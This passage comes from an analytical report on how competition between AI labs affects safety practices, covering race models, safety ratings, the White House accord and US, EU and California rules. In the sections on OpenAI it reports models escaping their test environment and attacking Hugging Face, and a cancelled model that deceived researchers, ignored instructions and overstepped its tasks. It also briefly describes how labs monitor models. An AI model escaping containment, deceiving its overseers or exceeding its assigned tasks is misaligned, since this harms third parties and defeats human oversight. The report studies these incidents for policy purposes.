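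Kaplan's remark is the most direct evidence that rivalry changed a lab's policy, because a senior manager gave rivalry as the reason, but it is still a company's account of its own motives. Anthropic also said the science of measuring these dangers had developed more slowly than it had hoped, which would have made the old promise hard to apply even without rivals.

The argument for such clauses is that a second dangerous model adds less risk than the first. Suppose one unguarded model gives criminals a 5% chance of carrying out a terrible attack, and a second raises it only to 6% because most of the criminals would have used the first anyway. This reasoning does not work for accidents that start inside a model. If each of two models has an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one does so is 9.75%, so the second lab adds nearly as much risk as the first.

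A clause of this kind could even discourage carelessness. In the earlier example of two labs and a large reward for early release, a lab that cut its testing earned $12 million instead of $10 million, but only $7 million once its rival had cut too. If the rival is certain to match the cut from the next release onward, the first lab gains $2 million once and then loses $3 million on every later release, so it is better off testing in full.

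But this depends on each lab seeing what its rival does. Suppose that at each release a lab has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that its rival has cut back, and then cutting back too. After six releases, the chance of at least one such mistake is 47%. OpenAI requires itself to confirm the facts before cutting back, which should make mistakes rarer. Its promise to stay more protective than the rival limits how far standards could fall, but also weakens the threat.

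### The warnings at OpenAI

In the best-documented case of hurry, from 2026, two OpenAI employees emailed executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times report based partly on those emails, says executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees said OpenAI added no further security measures.

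In July, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI's agents had communicated and worked together before the attack, according to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety.

The emails show that a release date took priority over a specific request for more monitoring, but not that a rival was the reason for the date. Companies without competitors also have deadlines because of promises to customers or investors. Joshua Saxe, an executive at another security company, inferred from outside OpenAI that rivalry was to blame. 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026) reports his view that OpenAI's security was what one would expect of a fast-growing lab more focused on beating competitors than on protecting itself.

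It is also unclear whether better monitoring would have stopped the attack. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (Yang, 2026) reports that OpenAI says it takes every safety report seriously and has slowed some of its development. Google, Meta and Anthropic have disclosed similar escapes, so the problem was not unique to OpenAI's management. The escapes could have happened because a race made all of the labs hurry, or because none of them yet knew how to contain such models.

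### Models that labs held back

Labs have also cancelled releases. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks during internal tests. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October and had expected it to be much better at working without human help. The company also paused training of its most advanced model.

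OpenAI released its next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, two and a half to seven weeks after the cancelled model was due. The delay was a real sacrifice because rivals were releasing models so often.

It is harder to establish why OpenAI cancelled the model. A model that ignores instructions and lies to its users is also a bad product, so OpenAI might have cancelled it purely to keep its customers. OpenAI was also under heavy scrutiny at the time for the attack on Hugging Face. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) connects the decision with a wider push in the industry to slow the development of autonomous systems until safety measures catch up. If that push reduced the fear of losing ground to competitors, it made holding back a model easier.

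Anthropic's handling of Mythos is better evidence of care for outsiders. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic limited the model to a small group of partners, such as banks and large technology companies, and added another 150 organisations in June. Many ordinary customers would have paid for a stronger model, and its main danger, its skill at hacking, threatened people other than those customers. But Anthropic also had commercial reasons for caution, since a major attack using Mythos could have driven away customers and brought stricter regulation.

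Developers have an extra reason to delay an open-weight model, because they can't recall it after release. OpenAI postponed its open-weight model twice in the summer of 2025, the second time to run more safety tests, and released it that August.

Rival labs have also worked together. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's public models and published the results. In December 2026, they jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first, and withheld the methods. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency urged an immediate upgrade of cryptographic standards.

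By withholding the methods, both labs gave up some publicity, since publishing would have shown how capable their models were. But neither had to delay a product, and both use the internet, which an attacker might have damaged. The announcement shows that competing labs can keep a dangerous discovery quiet when they sacrifice little by doing so, but slowing down their research would be a far larger sacrifice.

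### The argument that a careful leader helps

Anthropic has long argued that a successful lab with high standards can start a "race to the top". The early history of safety frameworks fits this claim. OpenAI published its framework three months after Anthropic's, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. But the British government was asking labs for such policies ahead of its AI summit in November 2023, so the labs may all have been responding to the same request.

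If labs copy each other's promises, they can also copy the exceptions, so copying can spread weaker rules as well as stronger ones. Anthropic's clause about careless rivals came six months before OpenAI's. In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, players tended to imitate both safe and unsafe choices.

Customers may encourage labs to compete on safety by paying for models they can trust. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made this argument at the White House in September: "Safety is how trust is earned." Anthropic and OpenAI, which lead in spending by Ramp's business customers, also get the two highest marks in the best-known rating of labs' safety practices. Businesses may prefer careful suppliers, or labs with more revenue may be able to afford larger safety teams. The first explanation is plausible for faults that customers notice, such as invented facts, but much less plausible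 for rare disasters.

### Grades for the labs

That rating is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, asks outside experts to grade companies on their safety practices. The July 2026 edition covers nine companies. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the overall results, and the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gives those from a year earlier.

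| Company | Score, July 2025 | Score, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 |

The highest grade any company got was a C+, on a scale where an A is worth 4 points and a C is worth 2. xAI fell from a D to an F in 2026, and DeepSeek and Mistral also got Fs that year.

Between the two editions, OpenAI's gap behind Anthropic fell from 0.54 to 0.38 points, and Google DeepMind's fell from 0.88 to 0.65. Anthropic's lead may have led its closest rivals to improve, but public pressure on all three labs could also explain the narrowing. The changes are small, and the institute used six reviewers in 2025 and seven in 2026, so some of the difference may come from the reviewers. xAI's lower grade suggests that any influence the leader has does not extend to every lab.

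The lowest grades in 2026 went to companies that trail the leaders, which might mean that being behind encourages risk. But leading labs have more money and receive more attention from journalists and governments, which might also explain the difference in grades.

The grades measure published policy more than actual testing. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) explains that seven reviewers graded 37 indicators, mostly from public documents and reporting. Only five of the nine companies answered the institute's survey. A lab that tests thoroughly but publishes little would get a low grade, and a well-written policy might raise a lab's grade above what its practice deserves.

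The best grade for information sharing was a B+. The best for "existential safety", meaning plans for keeping control of much more powerful AI, was a D+, and six companies got an F in that category. Labs do better at what outsiders can easily read about than at preparing for a danger that hasn't happened yet. That pattern resembles the effects of rewarding only visible work, though existential safety is also a much harder problem than information sharing.

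Newer ratings test the models themselves. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, so a model can't score well by refusing everything. One part checks whether refusals hold up against common tricks for getting around them. Whitehead's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (2026) reports that another new tracker found large differences in how models behave as agents, with open-weight models doing worst.

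Such scores let buyers reward some kinds of safety that they could not compare before. They may also lead labs to work on refusals and neglect dangers that nobody scores. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that new safety benchmarks and company policies are becoming more common, but not as fast as the use of AI is growing.

Incident counts are an even less reliable measure of a lab's safety, because a lab that looks hard for problems and publishes them can appear more dangerous than one that does neither. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six cases of worrying behaviour by its models under a new reporting framework, according to The Irish Times' *‘You do not answer to corporations or governments’* (2026). If customers react to such disclosures by leaving, rival labs learn not to publish their own.

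### How to tell whether competition is the cause

In these cases, labs sometimes hurried and sometimes held back. To find out whether rivalry caused either behavior, researchers would need to know what the same labs would have done with less competition.

A lab's internal plans could help show whether competition cuts safety testing. Suppose a lab schedules 40 days of testing for a model, a rival announces a surprise release, and the lab shortens the schedule to 25 days. If this happened often, and labs rarely shortened their schedules at other times, rivalry would be the likely reason. The records would also need to include which tests were dropped, because a lab might save 15 days by buying more computing power and still run every test.

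Researchers could also look for events that removed a competitor for reasons unrelated to its rivals' safety work, as they did with changes in English hospital policy. One such event came in June 2026, when the US government made Anthropic restrict its two strongest models because of their hacking capabilities. If rivalry shortens testing, other labs should have tested for longer while those models were off the market. But OpenAI was soon under a similar restriction. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" at the government's request, then released it to the public on 9 July. A delay during those weeks could therefore reflect the government's wishes rather than weaker competition.

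Researchers could test the opposite claim, that rivalry for customers makes labs careful, by comparing which faults lead labs to hold back models. Labs protecting their sales would hold back models with faults that customers notice, such as GPT-6.1 Astra's disobedience, more often than models with rare dangers to outsiders. If labs held back both equally often, something other than sales would have to explain it, such as managers' own values or fear of regulation.

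Labs do not publish the records needed to study how competition affects safety. The available documents and managers' statements are better evidence that competition weakened labs' safety promises than that it weakened their testing. The case that competition for customers improved safety is strong only for faults that also make a product worse.

### One page signed at the White House

A single lab's promise is fragile because the lab worries about its competitors, which is a reason to ask all labs to make the same promise. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as a one-page document that President Trump called "morally binding".

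Gan lists four layers of controls and audits. Each company monitors its models for dangerous abilities, such as skill with biological or chemical weapons, and for signs that they don't follow their developers' intentions. An internal team checks that these controls work. An independent auditor or evaluator examines them from outside, and an independent committee of the company's board oversees the results.

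The signatories will also meet regularly to agree on standards, which may raise antitrust concerns. The accord has no penalties for violations, no limits on the speed of research and no duty to publish audit results. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes it as a set of voluntary commitments.

It therefore affects only the minimum safety effort. A lab that arrives first still earns as much and owes as much for an accident as before, and it learns only what its rivals choose to share about their safety work at the meetings.

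Gan's race model with three labs gives a rough idea of how much extra safety effort could help if the race continued. The table shows results for different shares of computing power that every lab uses for safety.

| Share for safety | Share racing labs put into research | Share left for customers | Risk of catastrophe, racing | Risk under a common rule on speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 45% | 75% | 5.8% |
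| 10% | 59% | 31% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 0% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

If safety gets 25% and research stays at 50%, Gan's equations give a risk of about 46%. But safety work makes each month of research less dangerous, so the labs gain less by waiting and speed up, which cancels about a quarter of the reduction in risk.

So the accord would not slow the race in this model, but based on these figures, safety work can be valuable even if the race continues. The estimates of how much labs would speed up are probably too high, because in the last row the labs stop serving customers altogether without losing any revenue. A real lab that did this would soon run out of money for chips.

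The table does not show what the accord will achieve. The accord sets no minimum share of computing power for safety, and an audit might leave a lab's spending unchanged. Its effect depends largely on how good the auditors are and whether managers listen to them.

### Reasons to support the accord anyway

Outside auditors and an independent board committee address a problem that OpenAI's case exposed. Two employees who wanted better monitoring could appeal only to executives who were trying to meet a release date. A committee with no responsibility for that date might have decided differently. A bad audit result also gives a manager who wants to delay a launch a reason that colleagues find hard to dismiss.

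The accord covers the main American competitors, so a lab that hires more safety staff has less reason to fear that rivals will save money by hiring none. Regular meetings could also make safety work cheaper for all of them. In the tournament model, a lab keeps a good testing method to itself because sharing it helps its rival, but sharing becomes much more attractive if each lab contributes one method and receives five in return.

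Audits might also make reputation a stronger incentive for safety, if buyers learned the results. In the earlier example, a lab that earned $10 million a year and could save $5 million by testing less needed at least a 5% yearly chance of detection to stay honest. Accidents alone gave a 3% chance. An auditor with a 10% chance of finding and announcing the reduced testing would raise the total to about 13%, well above the threshold. But the accord allows a company to keep the auditor's findings private, which prevents customers from reacting to them. Publishing the main findings would be a simple improvement.

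Speed is another advantage of the accord, since Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start", according to Basu, while Trump's adviser David Sacks said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The text is compatible with both views and says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

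Hashim and colleagues report that the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. A deadline is easier to check than a general promise, and if every lab has to meet it, none can get ahead by delaying.

The main reason for doubt is that in 2025, when models were coming out quickly, companies were late to publish some of the safety reports they had promised the White House in 2023. They were late even though it is easy to check whether a report exists, and it is much harder to check whether an audit was thorough.

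### Government tests before release

A second voluntary scheme gives the US government access to strong models before their public release. It comes from an executive order of 2 June 2026, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) summarises the order's aims as encouraging innovation, reducing burdensome regulation and protecting computer systems from attack. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all welcomed it.

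In August, the White House reviewed the resulting framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Goryachev (2026) describes the framework in *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*. Companies may submit a model for government testing up to 30 days before release, with protections for confidential information. The White House decided not to publish the framework, so outsiders cannot compare its tests with what the labs already do.

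A lab that delays a release by 30 days for testing can lose its lead if its rivals don't wait too. In November, Anthropic's new model came out eight days before OpenAI's and nine days before Google's. If Anthropic alone had started a 30-day test on its release date, its model would have come out three weeks after both rivals'. If a rule had made all three labs wait 30 days, testers would have had a month, and the models would have come out in the same order with the same gaps, leaving the advantage of releasing first unchanged.

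A voluntary scheme offers no such guarantee. The government's requests to Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer of 2026 suggest that refusing may be difficult in practice, but restricting one lab at a time can change which lab is ahead. A lab might then lobby officials for better treatment than its rivals.

The confidentiality rules hide a lab's capabilities from its competitors. In most of the race models this is an advantage, because close rivals take more risks when they know how close they are. But the rules also prevent labs from learning from each other's safety results. The government could warn labs about a shared fault without revealing how capable each lab's AI model is.

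### Rules in Europe and California

The European Union and California have gone further and passed laws. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test the models, protect them against theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary, but the law also applies to companies that don't sign. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

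A company that signs the code's safety chapter sends the regulator a report on each model's risks and safeguards, normally before the model reaches the European market. In many cases it must also use independent evaluators. Companies publish only summaries of these reports, and only where this helps to reduce the risks. The code therefore mainly sets a minimum for safety work and gives rivals little information.

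Unlike the accord, the AI Act has penalties. From August 2026, the European Commission can fine such developers up to 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A lab with revenue of $20 billion could be fined $600 million, which is large enough to matter even if the risk of being caught is small. But labs are fined for breaking the rules, not for the harm their models do, so the fine gives them no added reason to take more care than the rules require.

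California's law, SB 53, relies mainly on disclosure. It took effect in January 2026, and its main duties apply to developers that build very large models and have yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and release a report with each new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who warn about catastrophic risks.

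This law makes it a violation to publish a report weeks after the model, which previously only broke a promise. Rivals, customers and journalists can read the reports. If a lab has cut back on safety because it wrongly believes that others are careless, good reports could correct the mistake. They could also show that rivals are doing less.

Under SB 53, each lab still writes its own framework and may change it if it publishes the reasons, so the law does not prevent the weakening of promises described above. It may also discourage strong promises, since breaking them is now illegal. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. In the two-lab example, being early was worth $5 million. The fine alone would not deter a lab that gained that much by cutting a test, but the bad publicity might.

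### Three bills before Congress

Hashim and colleagues compare three proposals for federal laws, none of which Congress had passed by 4 December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with its own system for testing advanced AI, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive proposal and sets no binding federal safety standards. Blocking a model would still remove the reward for releasing it, but labs would have to guess what might lead to a block. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before any advanced model is released, which Hashim and colleagues describe as making the Trump administration's current approach official.

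Requiring approval before release makes a lab's reward depend on safety. Suppose the regulator rejects some models that had only a shortened test, and a rejected model earns nothing. In the two-lab example with the large reward, a lab earns $12 million if it cuts its testing and its rival does not. If the regulator rejects more than one in six such models, the lab's average earnings fall below the $10 million it would get by testing in full. However, the regulator would have to recognise the dangerous models, and a bad test would delay releases without making them much safer. Approval before release also does little to prevent accidents during development, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

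The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would change the most. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and could observe models before release. Developers would be liable when their models took unintended actions that harmed third parties, so labs would pay for more of the damage that others now bear. The government could also limit how fast capabilities grow, which comes closer than any of the other measures to the common rule in Gan's model. Most of the draft's provisions would take 18 months to start.

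| Measure | Legal force | What it mainly changes |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary | Minimum safety effort |
| US access before release | Voluntary, with government pressure | Minimum testing, and the order of release if only some labs wait |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary guide to a binding law | Minimum safety effort |
| California's SB 53 | Law | What rivals and the public can see |
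| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Minimum safety effort, and the prize for any model the government blocks |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | The prize, which depends on approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Liability, minimum safety effort and possibly speed |

Only the last of these would affect both liability and speed, but it could do harm if officials set the limits badly. A limit that is easy for the leaders to meet but expensive for newcomers would protect the leaders from competition, and a limit on American labs alone would help foreign labs, such as the Chinese open-weight developers, catch up.
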